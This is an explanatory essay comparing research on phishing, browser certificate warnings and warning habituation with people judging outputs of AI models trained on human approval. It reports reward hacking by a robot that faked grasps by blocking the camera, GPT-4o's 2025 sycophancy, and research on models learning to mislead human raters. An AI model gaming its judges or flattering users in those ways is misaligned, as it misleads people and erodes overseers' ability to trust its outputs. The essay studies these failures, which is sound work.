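# What research on phishing, security warnings and dark patterns teaches about people judging AI outputs

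## Judging material that was built to win approval

An accountant gets an email from a supplier with an invoice attached and has to decide whether to open the file. A programmer is using a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands by itself, and it requests permission to run a command. A law student asks a chatbot about time limits, gets three confidently worded paragraphs, and wonders whether they can go into an essay.

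People judging an email, a command or an explanation of the law all have to say yes or no based on how it looks. They can't see on the screen who really sent the email, what the command will do to the machine, or whether the explanation is correct. Finding out takes longer than saying yes, which takes a second. What they are judging may also have reached them partly because similar things tend to get approved.

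Researchers have spent about twenty years studying how people judge phishing emails, security warnings and manipulative web pages. Judging AI answers is a newer problem. Companies now train AI models partly on whether people approve of their answers, so readers are judging material tuned to win approval. It is far from clear how many of the older findings apply to these readers. Those that do could save AI developers from repeating experiments.

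Here, "judge" means the person who must decide whether to accept an email, a prompt, an interface choice or a model's output. "Optimized output" means text, code or an action from a model that was rewarded in training when human judges, or a stand-in for them, approved of what it produced.

### Warnings, phishing and dark patterns

Reuter, Lo Iacono and Benlian (2022), in *A quarter century of usable security and privacy research*, date the start of usable security to around 1996. The field studies whether ordinary people can use the software that protects them. In one of its founding papers, *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with a good interface by the general standards of the day. They gave participants 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message, and most failed. Research on warnings is part of this field and studies whether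 people who see a browser warning read it, understand it and turn back.

Phishing means sending messages that falsely appear to come from someone trustworthy, in order to steal information or install malicious software. Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, trace it back to at least 1995. Das, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *All About Phishing*, report that the earliest papers they found were from 2004 and the first user study was from 2005. Only 51 of the 367 phishing papers they collected from one large computing library studied people. The quality of the user studies is also uneven, and 45 of the 82 that Baki and Verma reviewed did not report enough data to calculate the size of an effect.

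Harry Brignull, a designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that get people to buy, sign up for or agree to things they didn't intend to. He now prefers "deceptive patterns". *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) gives the example of a settings screen on which a user must click 32 buttons to turn off all notifications.

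### How a model learns what people approve of

The standard way to train a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it does more of whatever earns a high score. Scores are easy to get in a game, but somebody has to supply them for an essay or a piece of advice. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that human ratings are slow, costly and inconsistent.

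To ask less of people, developers show them two outputs and ask only which is better. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described an early version in which people compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour. The method worked even when the raters didn't understand the algorithm.

Next the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a number r, and training pushes down the quantity

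−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where x is the prompt, y the answer the person preferred, y′ the other answer, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores both answers equally, it gives the person's choice a probability of one half and the penalty is 0.69. If it puts the preferred answer two points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.13. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model towards whatever scores high. The reward model does the scoring because training needs far more scores than people could supply.

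Truth enters that formula only through the person's choice, and a person who cannot tell a right answer from a plausible one will sometimes choose the plausible one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between what developers want (such as a correct answer), what a hurried rater approves, and what the reward model predicts. Training optimizes only for the prediction. Where raters have a blind spot, the reward model has probably learned it, and the language model can then raise its score with answers that only look right. Wen and colleagues measured this effect with human judges.

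This can happen even while the model improves. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and a rater approves all the right ones but also 12 of the wrong ones. If training kept only the approved answers, the share of wrong answers would fall from 30% to about 15%, but every remaining wrong answer would be one the rater had missed. Actual RLHF shifts the probabilities of answers rather than filtering them, and human approval is usually one training signal among several, so the effect may be weaker, but it pushes in the same direction.

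OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case in which researchers wanted a robot to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added thick white lines to the picture as visual cues to help the judges see better.

### Deception with and without a deceiver

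Phishing is an example of pressure by intent, in which someone designs material to deceive the judge. Nobody told the robot to fake a grasp, but it was under pressure by selection. A process that keeps whatever judges accept can produce misleading material even when nobody means to deceive.

Selection is much older than RLHF. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to two random groups of users and keeps the version that does better on some measure. Suppose the measure is clicks on ads in search results, and one version has a smaller "Sponsored" label. That version may well win because fewer people notice that they are clicking on ads, even if nobody at the company intended this. Baroni and colleagues define deceptive patterns by intention and distinguish them from anti-patterns, which are bad designs that come from ignorance or inexperience. The smaller label fits neither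 definition well, because its designers knew their job and may have meant no harm.

ChatGPT had a similar problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside several other changes. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which OpenAI's written standard for its models discourages. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users in an A/B test liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured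 users' approval, and rewarding approval was what had gone wrong in training.

The difference between intent and selection also matters to the person judging. A phisher wants something in particular, usually a click, a password or a payment, so an alert accountant can ask what the sender stands to gain. That question does not help the law student much, because nobody gains from a wrong answer about time limits, and the mistake could be anywhere that raters tended not to look. But a phisher can study one accountant and change tactics the same afternoon, which is not possible with a finished training run. Intent and selection can also combine, as when a phisher sends out ten versions of an email and reuses the most successful one.

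Research on automation offers useful guidance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information, in settings from aviation to medical diagnosis with AI. People follow a system's bad advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. A review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found the bias in both novices and experts and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

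In automation, the machine's errors are usually unrelated to the operator's weaknesses. A sensor ices up or a programmer forgets a condition, and chance determines whether the resulting error is glaring or subtle. Training an AI on human approval raises the share of subtle errors, because glaring errors lose reward and subtle ones often do not. So the automation findings, discouraging as they are, probably describe an easier task than judging AI outputs.

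### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which radar researchers began and psychologists took up in the 1950s, can be used to measure how well a judge performs. For example, a judge might review 1,000 model outputs, 10 of which are bad, and catch 60% of the bad ones while wrongly rejecting 5% of the good ones.

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 6 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 10 |
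| Good output | about 50 (false alarms) | about 940 | 990 |

The base rate, meaning the share of all outputs that are bad, is 1% here. This judge rejected about 56 outputs and was right about 6 of them, or roughly one in nine. The reason is mostly the base rate rather than carelessness. There are 99 good outputs for every bad one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more wrong rejections than right ones. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were bad, the same judge would catch 60 and raise 45 false alarms, so more than half of the rejections would be right.

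Overall accuracy is no help here. The judge in the table is right about 95% of the time, while someone who accepts everything unread is right 99% of the time and catches nothing. (Rarity also changes how people behave, as phishing experiments have found, so the 60% would probably not hold still.)

Two separate things lie behind the 60% and the 5%. Discriminability is how well the judge can tell bad items from good ones, and response bias is how readily the judge calls an item bad, whatever their ability to tell the difference. The usual measure of discriminability is d-prime:

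d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For this judge, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. A more suspicious judge with the same d′ might catch 83% of the bad outputs but also reject 17% of the good ones, which means 8 catches instead of 6 and about 170 false alarms instead of 50. Similarly, a warning that only makes people more suspicious would lead them to catch more bad outputs and raise many more false alarms, without making them better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

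Approval training could reduce discriminability (d′) by making bad outputs look more like good ones. If d′ fell to 1 and the judge still rejected 5% of good outputs, the judge would catch only about 26% of bad outputs, down from 60%. The judge would reject nearly as many outputs overall as before, and so would have little reason to suspect that anything had changed.

### Five questions for comparing cases

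Five questions help to decide whether a finding from another setting, such as one about fake invoices, also holds for chatbot answers. One is whether the material was shaped by a deceiver, a process of selection, both or neither. For example, when researchers plant random mistakes in an AI system's advice, the results are stronger evidence about how people judge random mistakes than about how they judge the mistakes that remain after a system is trained to win approval.

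The share of rejections that are correct depends on how rare bad items are. If half of the 1,000 outputs were bad, 92% of the rejections by the judge in the table would be right. A laboratory study with that balance can make people look like excellent detectors, even though the same people could raise eight false alarms for every bad item they catch at work, where bad items are rarer.

Finding out whether an item is what it seems takes more time and effort in some cases than in others. The accountant can ring the supplier on a number already on file, but the law student may have to read a statute and a couple of cases, which is the work the chatbot was meant to save. The effort of checking can affect how much people rely on AI advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on people who take such advice. Explanations from the AI could make them rely on it too much, but reduced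 that over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with solving the task alone.

People may not find out whether their judgment was right. Baki and Verma begin with an invented victim, Alice, who downloads a free book from what seems to be a friend and learns of her mistake a few hours later, when she finds her files encrypted. Whitten and Tygar thought a lack of feedback was more typical of security, and added that someone who leaves a secret unprotected even briefly can never be sure that nobody read it. People learn even less from false alarms, since a student who rejects a good answer gets no later sign that it was good.

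People judging AI outputs are often trying to get something else done. Whitten and Tygar observed that people use computers to send email or download software, and that security is usually a secondary goal. Reuter and colleagues go further, saying that protection is never the user's main task and that people will deliberately avoid or get around any measure that hinders the main one. The 2010 review of automation research likewise found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The programmer with the coding agent wants working software by the end of the day, and the permission request delays that work.

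## Browser certificate warnings

Someone who opens a bank's website occasionally gets a full-page warning instead, with a button for turning back and a less obvious link for continuing. Few decisions in computer security have been studied as much as whether to continue. Researchers first watched people make this choice in laboratory studies of a few dozen people each, and later counted the choices of millions of browser users.

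### What the browser checks

Browsers use HTTPS to exchange encrypted data with websites. Encryption does little good if the site is an impostor, so the browser first checks the site's identity. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works. The site's operator gets a certificate, a small file that ties the site's address to its encryption key and is signed by a certificate authority, usually a company. When a browser connects, the site sends the certificate, and the browser checks that the signature traces back to an authority on the device's trusted list, that the certificate covers the right address, and that it has not expired. If any check fails, the browser shows a warning and doesn't load the page. Many papers call these "SSL warnings" because the encryption is known as SSL or TLS.

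A failed certificate check can mean that someone is attacking the connection. Whoever controls the network between the user and the site, such as a stranger running the wifi in a café, can pose as the site and read everything that passes through. Facebook users in Syria saw certificate warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly did this.

But many ordinary faults cause the same checks to fail. An administrator forgets to renew a certificate, or gets one for www.example.com that doesn't cover example.com. A laptop with its clock set to the wrong year treats a valid certificate as expired. An office firewall decrypts traffic to inspect it and signs replacement certificates that an employee's phone isn't set up to trust.

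Acer and colleagues studied 361 million error reports that Chrome users had volunteered over a year. Browser security experts read more than 2,000 of them by hand, sometimes researching obscure network equipment, and then wrote rules that identified the cause of about two-thirds of all the reports. More than half of the errors came from the user's own device or network rather than from the website. Among the websites at fault, governments ran 65% of the most-visited ones, which teaches people to click through warnings on pages where they pay their taxes.

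An attacker who controls the connection can also block the error report, so we can't tell from these data how rare attacks are. Acer and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of warnings a month appear when there is no attack. They cite an earlier network study with a false warning rate of 1.54%. At that rate, a million connections would produce 15,400 false warnings. If those connections also included ten real attacks and the browser caught them all, about one warning in 1,500 would be real.

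### Signs that people overlook

In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, listed what has to happen before a warning protects anyone. People have to notice the warning, keep their attention on it long enough to read it, understand what it means and what to do, believe it, care enough to act, and be able to do so. If any step fails, the warning is useless. The list is helpful because different failures need different remedies. Larger type may help someone who overlooked the warning, but not someone who read it and thought it was wrong.

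The padlock beside a web address is a passive indicator, which means people can ignore it without doing anything, and they often do. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) gave 67 customers of one bank online banking tasks on a laptop that removed security signs one after another. The padlock and "https" disappeared first, and all 63 participants whose behaviour the researchers could confirm still typed in their passwords.

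The researchers next removed the picture that each customer had chosen for the bank to show at login as proof that the site was real. They replaced it with an upgrade notice that misspelt "maintenance". The bank had repeatedly told its customers not to log in without the picture, but 58 of 60 logged in anyway. The last clue, a full-page warning copied from Internet Explorer 7, was the only one that stopped many people, and 30 of 57 still continued past it.

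The full-page warning was interruptive, meaning that it stopped the task until the person responded. It always came last, so some participants may already have been suspicious. An experiment by Egelman and colleagues, which *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews, gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers sent phishing emails to sixty people who thought they were in a study about shopping. Among those who clicked, 90% of the people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning fell for the attack, compared with 45% of those who saw its interruptive warning and none of those who saw Firefox's interruptive warning.

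Laboratory studies probably make people look more reckless than they are when participants have nothing of their own at stake. In the study by Schechter and colleagues, 36% of participants who used their own bank accounts went past the full-page warning, compared with 63% of those who played an invented customer. Telling some role-players that their character worried about security did not make them more careful. One participant said he ignored the warning because he then saw the right picture, so he trusted a familiar sign of safety over a much more explicit warning.

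Browser makers kept adding passive indicators for years. One was a company's name, shown next to the address of a site with an extended-validation certificate, for which the issuing authority also verifies the company's legal identity. In two small laboratory studies, this label did not help people spot phishing sites or affect their decisions. Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google then ran a far larger test, described in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019). They removed the label for some Chrome users during normal browsing and found that most measures of behaviour stayed the same. That year, Chrome moved the label from the address bar to a panel that opens on a click.

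In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. *An Update on the Lock Icon*, the Chrome team's explanation, focused on whether people understood the padlock rather than whether they noticed it. In the team's research, only 11% of participants knew precisely what it meant. Many people thought it showed that a site was trustworthy, but it only showed that the connection was encrypted, and by then nearly all phishing sites had one too.

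### Whether ignoring warnings makes sense

For a while, interruptive warnings looked nearly as ineffective. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) surveyed 409 people and then watched 100 others look up information on websites that triggered certificate warnings. On a bank's site, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a more elaborate warning. People were slightly less careful on a university library's site. Fewer than half of the survey's respondents could explain a certificate warning correctly, and one thought that owning a Mac was enough protection. iTnews' *Browser SSL warnings shown to be ineffective* quotes Cranor, a co-author: "People don't read warnings and don't understand them when they do read them."

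Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thought users might be right to ignore security advice. His paper *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that people who give such advice count the harm from attacks but overlook the time and effort needed to follow it. Everyone who follows the advice spends that time, while only a few would ever have become victims. Herley estimated that if users spent even a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, that time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. He found the case for heeding certificate warnings weakest because, as far as he could tell, every one was a false alarm, so users gained nothing by reading them carefully.

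The argument is strong against advice for the average user, but weaker for people whose losses would be far above average, such as a dissident whose messages could lead to prison. It also assumes that the number of attacks is fixed. If everyone ignored certificate warnings, intercepting connections would become more profitable, and attackers would presumably do it more often.

Akhawe and Felt questioned whether people really ignore warnings. They used the usage statistics that Chrome and Firefox collect from consenting users to record more than 25 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

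| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware site | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So people heeded most warnings of each kind, except Chrome's certificate warnings. This contradicts the claim that users never pay attention, but it is weaker evidence against Herley's economic argument. The malware and phishing warnings relied on Google's list of dangerous sites, which had so few mistakes that Akhawe and Felt treat the number as negligible. Certificate warnings were usually false alarms. People ignored the unreliable warnings more often than the reliable ones, which is roughly what Herley would predict if people put their effort where it benefits them.

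Reliability can't explain why the certificate figure in Chrome was twice that in Firefox, though. Part of the gap may come from counting, because Firefox let people save an exception for a site, while Chrome showed them the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and clicked through to another on nine visits would have a click-through rate of 90% in Chrome, but 50% in Firefox if they saved an exception the first time. Chrome also didn't let people click through on some important sites, such as PayPal, and Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers. The rest presumably had to do with the design of the warnings and with fatigue from seeing them repeatedly in Chrome.

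People seemed to take in at least some of what was on the screen. Chrome's warning included the type of error in its main text, and users clicked through 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox showed the type of error in a second window, after people had mostly made up their minds, and it made little difference to whether they clicked through. Almost nobody looked for more detail. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details.

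### Obeying a warning without understanding it

The 70% figure embarrassed Google into redesigning the warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues mainly wanted people to understand the warning, and treated getting them to turn back, which they called adherence, as second best. Understanding it meant knowing that the danger came from the network rather than the website, that it threatened the person's data on that one site, and that a false alarm was less likely on a well-run site such as a bank's.

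The warning was rewritten to follow advice from the research literature. The old version used terms like "certificate" and "security credentials" and required an American eleventh-grade reading level. The new one had the heading "Your connection is not private", followed by a sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. Its reading level was between sixth and seventh grade.

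To test understanding, Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys, with warning texts from several browsers. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might lead to malware or to a hacker reading the email. The correct answer was the hacker, which 38% chose with Chrome's old text and 49% with the new text. That is an improvement, but people guessing between the two answers would also be right about half the time. Most respondents thought that ignoring a warning on a bank's site would expose everything on the survey's list, including documents on their own computer, and no wording changed that. Whichever text they saw, respondents still rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site.

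The effect on behaviour was much larger. In the summer of 2014 Felt and colleagues randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to different warnings. With the old text and old layout, people turned back 30.9% of the time. The new text raised this to 32.1% in the old layout and 58.3% in a new one. The new layout had a bright blue button for going back, and people who wanted to go on first had to click "Advanced" to find a plain grey link. Adding a yellow background, which the team had expected to make the warning more effective, lowered the figure to 53.3%.

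The better wording raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the better layout raised it by about 26. The button for continuing was slightly bigger with the new text, which may have hidden part of the wording's effect. When Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain the gain.

People had become more likely to obey the warnings, but not much better informed. Felt and colleagues called their method "opinionated design". Like designers of dark patterns, they made one choice large and colourful and the other, a link, hard to find, but they did it to steer users towards safety. The team worried about making the link hard to find and watched Chrome's help pages for complaints from people who couldn't find it.

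It is also unclear how much the extra adherence improved safety. Chrome recorded how often people turned back, but not whether there was an attack. Nearly all certificate errors are harmless, so most of the people who turned back were rejecting a safe website. In signal detection terms, the new layout changed response bias, but it is unknown whether it changed discriminability. Greater caution alone would still have helped. Suppose that people had been turning back from 31% of harmless errors and 50% of attacks. If they became cautious enough to turn back from 58% of harmless errors, with no change in d′, they would also turn back from about 76% of attacks.

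*An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had responded to a real warning. People who ignored the warning had reasons that depended heavily on the situation, and no single failure stood out, not even habituation, the weakening response to something seen repeatedly. Familiarity with the site matters. Chrome users have consistently heeded malware warnings about sites that were new to them, but on some days they ignored more than half of the warnings about sites they had visited before. They may well have read and understood these warnings, but they trusted the site more, so the step that failed on Cranor's list was belief.

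### Fewer warnings

If most warnings are wrong, the obvious remedy is to show fewer of them. Acer and colleagues built four changes into Chrome to deal with common harmless causes of certificate warnings, and expected them to replace about a quarter of all such warnings. For example, a user whose computer has the wrong date now gets an accurate message about the clock that is easy to act on. Website operators have also had less excuse for faulty certificates since 2015, when the nonprofit authority Let's Encrypt began issuing free ones that software can renew automatically.

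Better defaults spare people the decision. Sites without HTTPS have no certificate to check, so for a long time browsers loaded them without stopping the user, even though anyone on the network could read or alter the page. According to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*, 95% to 99% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS by 2020, and the share then levelled off.

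Google waited until most of the web used HTTPS before making warnings about the remaining sites standard. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome 154, scheduled for October 2026, would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Google had already switched this on for a small share of users in Chrome 141, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Turn HTTPS on by Default for Public Sites* (2025), and planned to include people with its Enhanced Safe Browsing setting in April 2026. Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) describes how Chrome limits interruptions by first trying HTTPS by itself and warning only if that fails on a site that is new to the user or that they rarely visit. When much of the web was still unencrypted, the same prompt would have appeared too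 often for users to tolerate.

These gains are hard to compare on one scale, but wording clearly helped least. For every 100 certificate warnings, the new text made about one more person turn back, and the new layout about 26 more. Fixing harmless causes was expected to replace about 25 of the 100 warnings. Those 25 are arguably worth more, because people who turn back from a harmless error lose a page they wanted, which doesn't happen when the browser handles the error. The spread of HTTPS probably helped more than any of these changes, since it protects people who never see a warning.

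### Disclaimers and confidence labels

Chatbots usually carry small print saying that the AI can make mistakes. This is a passive indicator, and judging by the padlock and the extended-validation label, most people will stop noticing it, if they ever did. That is an inference from browsers, although researchers have begun to test disclaimers on AI agents directly. Unlike the padlock, the small print is the same under every answer, right or wrong, so even a law student who reads it every time learns nothing about which of the three paragraphs on time limits to doubt. At best it gets the student to check, and then it matters how long checking takes.

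A confidence label that varies from answer to answer could work better than a fixed one. The browser studies suggest using it rarely, putting it in the main text, since almost nobody opens "Help me understand", and attaching it to something specific, such as one doubtful date. A label that made a student confirm a doubtful answer before copying it would probably get more attention, but if it were usually wrong, students would learn to ignore it, as users did with Chrome's old certificate warning. Layout may also matter more than wording, as it did in browsers. But turning back from a faulty website usually takes little effort, whereas a student who rejects an answer has to do the research alone, so a layout that encourages turning back might have less effect.

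Certificate warnings differ from warnings on AI outputs mainly in the test behind them. A certificate has a signature, an address and a date, all of which software can check. When Acer and colleagues ran 2.3 million sets of certificates through three systems, the systems agreed on validity 99.87% of the time. Often no comparable test exists for a chatbot's answer. The developer can prompt the model for a confidence rating, but the same training shaped both its ratings and its answers. If raters liked confident mistakes during that training, a label based on the model's rating may show high confidence in the same mistakes.

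A program can test parts of a chatbot's answer, such as whether a cited court case exists, and a label could report the result. This would be useful, but it is as narrow as a certificate check, which shows that the browser has reached the right address but not that the site's owner is honest. People misread the padlock as a sign that the owner is honest, and a student could easily take "citations verified" to mean that the cases support the argument.

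The lack of a test also makes it hard to copy what worked best in browsers. Google could trace a false alarm to a wrong clock, fix the cause and count how many warnings disappeared. To do the same for confidence labels, a developer would first have to know which flagged answers were right, and for questions like the student's that means paying a lawyer to read them.

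## How people stop seeing repeated warnings

Someone who clicks through a warning for the twentieth time may have decided that it isn't worth reading, or may hardly have looked at it. A browser's usage statistics would be the same in both cases. Herley described users who ignore certificate warnings because every one so far has been a false alarm. These users are making a choice, and they might choose differently if the warnings became more reliable. People who hardly look because of habituation aren't making a choice, so they might not notice a more reliable warning that looks the same as before.

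### An automatic response

Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning, and biologists have found it in people, rats, fish, insects and single-celled organisms. It lets an animal save its energy for what matters to its survival. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) says people overlook warnings because of habituation rather than wilful carelessness. The standard definition of habituation, quoted in *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects*, excludes tired eyes and tired muscles.

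In the theory that Vance and colleagues draw on, the brain forms a model of something when it first appears and unconsciously compares what it sees later with that model. The response weakens if they match and recovers if they don't. It also partly recovers after a break, because the model fades from memory. These predictions help distinguish habituation from choice, since a person who has decided that a warning is pointless has no reason to change their mind overnight or because its background has turned red.

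*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to observe habituation to warnings within a single session. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small regions of the brain as a sign of how active they are. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

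In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues showed 22 people 20 warnings and 20 screenshots of everyday software, six times each, and asked only whether each picture was common in their experience. In most of the brain regions that responded to repetition, activity fell steadily over the six showings. The anterior insula, a region associated with fear and anxiety, responded more strongly to the warnings than to the software, but that response faded at about the same rate. Activity that tends to accompany mind wandering rose. General tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because screenshots that people saw only once still produced a stronger response almost everywhere. Participants knew that the warnings were mock-ups and had nothing to click through, so the fading probably didn't reflect a decision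 to take a risk.

Reading time can fall just as fast. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 within three showings. Some of this drop is harmless, since people who know what a message says don't need to read it again. It becomes a problem when the message changes and people respond as though it hadn't.

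### Five days of scans

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days, which is closer to ordinary life than a single session, while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed from one showing to the next. A polymorphic warning might gain a symbol, turn red, jiggle or zoom in. The researchers chose these four changes because, of the twelve they had tried in earlier scans, these held people's attention best.

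People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the average fell by about a quarter of a point with each repetition, or three-quarters of a point between the first showing and the fourth. It rose by 0.37 overnight, roughly half of the loss, so each day tended to start a little lower than the one before. The scans also showed recovery after the first three nights, but no significant recovery after the fourth. Changing the warnings' look slowed the decline on both measures but did not increase the overnight recovery.

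### Three weeks of app permissions

Fifteen people is a small sample, though a common size for brain-scan studies, and people in a scanner risk nothing by looking away from a picture. Vance and colleagues therefore also ran a field experiment to see how people respond to warnings on their own phones. They built an Android app store and asked students to install, try and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. They falsely told the students that the store was unconnected to the research.

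Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Many were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. But more than a third of the warnings included one of four permissions that students had been instructed to refuse: charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time, or selling their browsing data. Students had to pass a short quiz on these four before they started, and they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them.

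Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part long enough to be included in the analysis. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The warning's design stayed the same for 55 of them and changed each time for the other 47. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at first. By the end of the three weeks, students with the fixed design rejected 55% and students with the changing design rejected 76%. Even in the fixed design, the list of permissions differed from app to app, so new text alone was apparently not enough to keep people reading.

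Some of the decline may have been deliberate. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so students could have learned that it was safe to ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it was equally true of both groups. Any boredom with the task presumably affected both groups too. The 21-point gap between the groups at the end is therefore better evidence of habituation than either group's decline. Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after a break of a day or more, which fits habituation better than deliberate choice, although that result was only just statistically significant.

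The analysis counted only warnings that included a risky request, so a student who had become warier of every app would have scored as well as one who read each list carefully. The result therefore can't separate discriminability from response bias.

Most of these experiments come from one group of researchers, whose members also wrote the 2020 scanning study, so that study is not an independent replication. Some independent support comes from research outside the security field. In a seven-day study with 104 participants, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) tested ways to interrupt endless scrolling on short-video apps. A standard pop-up worked at first but quickly lost its effect.

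Habituation is less evident in browser data. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning kept its effect for months, and habituation did not stand out in the survey by Reeder and colleagues. Frequency may explain the difference, because most people probably go weeks without seeing a certificate warning, which gives their attention far more time to recover than a single night does.

### Making people handle the text

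A more forceful remedy is to make people do something with the important words before they can continue. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several such designs in *Your Attention Please* (2013). One blocked the button for a few seconds while the key text appeared letter by letter, another made people drag the mouse across the text, and a third made them retype it.

To see how these held up under habituation, the researchers paid people to dismiss the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes, and 872 finished the task. About halfway through, a line that had only been counting the dismissals changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. With a plain dialog, 14% of people obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared and 61% never did. Printing the line in yellow on black made almost no difference. With the designs that blocked the button, between 44%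 and 74% obeyed at once, and retyping worked best. (People who found these designs annoying may also have been keener to try "No", which would exaggerate the benefit.)

This experiment had no group that had seen the dialog only a few times, so it couldn't measure how much the repetition had reduced attention. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added such groups. With a plain dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Repetition also reduced the share with some designs meant to attract attention, but not with the two that made people interact with the changed text itself. Retyping a name holds attention better than a delay because people have to read the name to retype it, while they can look elsewhere during a delay.

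In the 2013 paper, the researchers also tested the designs on people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game seemed to need Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plugin, and a dialog asked permission to install it. The dialog listed the publisher as Microsoft for some participants and as "Miicr0s0ft" for others. Afterwards the researchers asked participants to pick the publisher's name from a list.

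| | Plain dialog | Retyping the name |
|---|---|---|
| Fake publisher: installed, could not identify the name | 51% | 8% |
| Fake publisher: installed, could identify the name | 10% | 24% |
| Fake publisher: did not install | 39% | 68% |
| Real publisher: installed | 63% | 60% |

With the plain dialog, people installed the fake software almost as often as the real software. Retyping made them much more likely to refuse the fake but barely changed how often they installed the real software, so their ability to tell the two apart (d′) rose from about 0.1 to 0.7.

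But nearly a quarter of the people who had to retype the fake name could identify it afterwards and had installed the software anyway. Some may have copied the letters without finding them odd. Others may have seen that the name was odd but not worried, since people in pilot tests who spotted the errors often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. More attention would not have helped either group, because they had already noticed the name and failed at understanding or belief, which are separate steps on Cranor's list.

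Retyping can also deter people from allowing safe requests. In a second experiment, a game asked for access either to every file on the computer or only to a website cookie. Retyping cut the share of people who allowed access to every file from 51% to 7%, but it also cut the share who allowed access to the harmless cookie from 57% to 23%. These figures are rough because only about 30 people saw each retyping dialog. Many of those people seem to have given up.

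### When ordinary messages look like warnings

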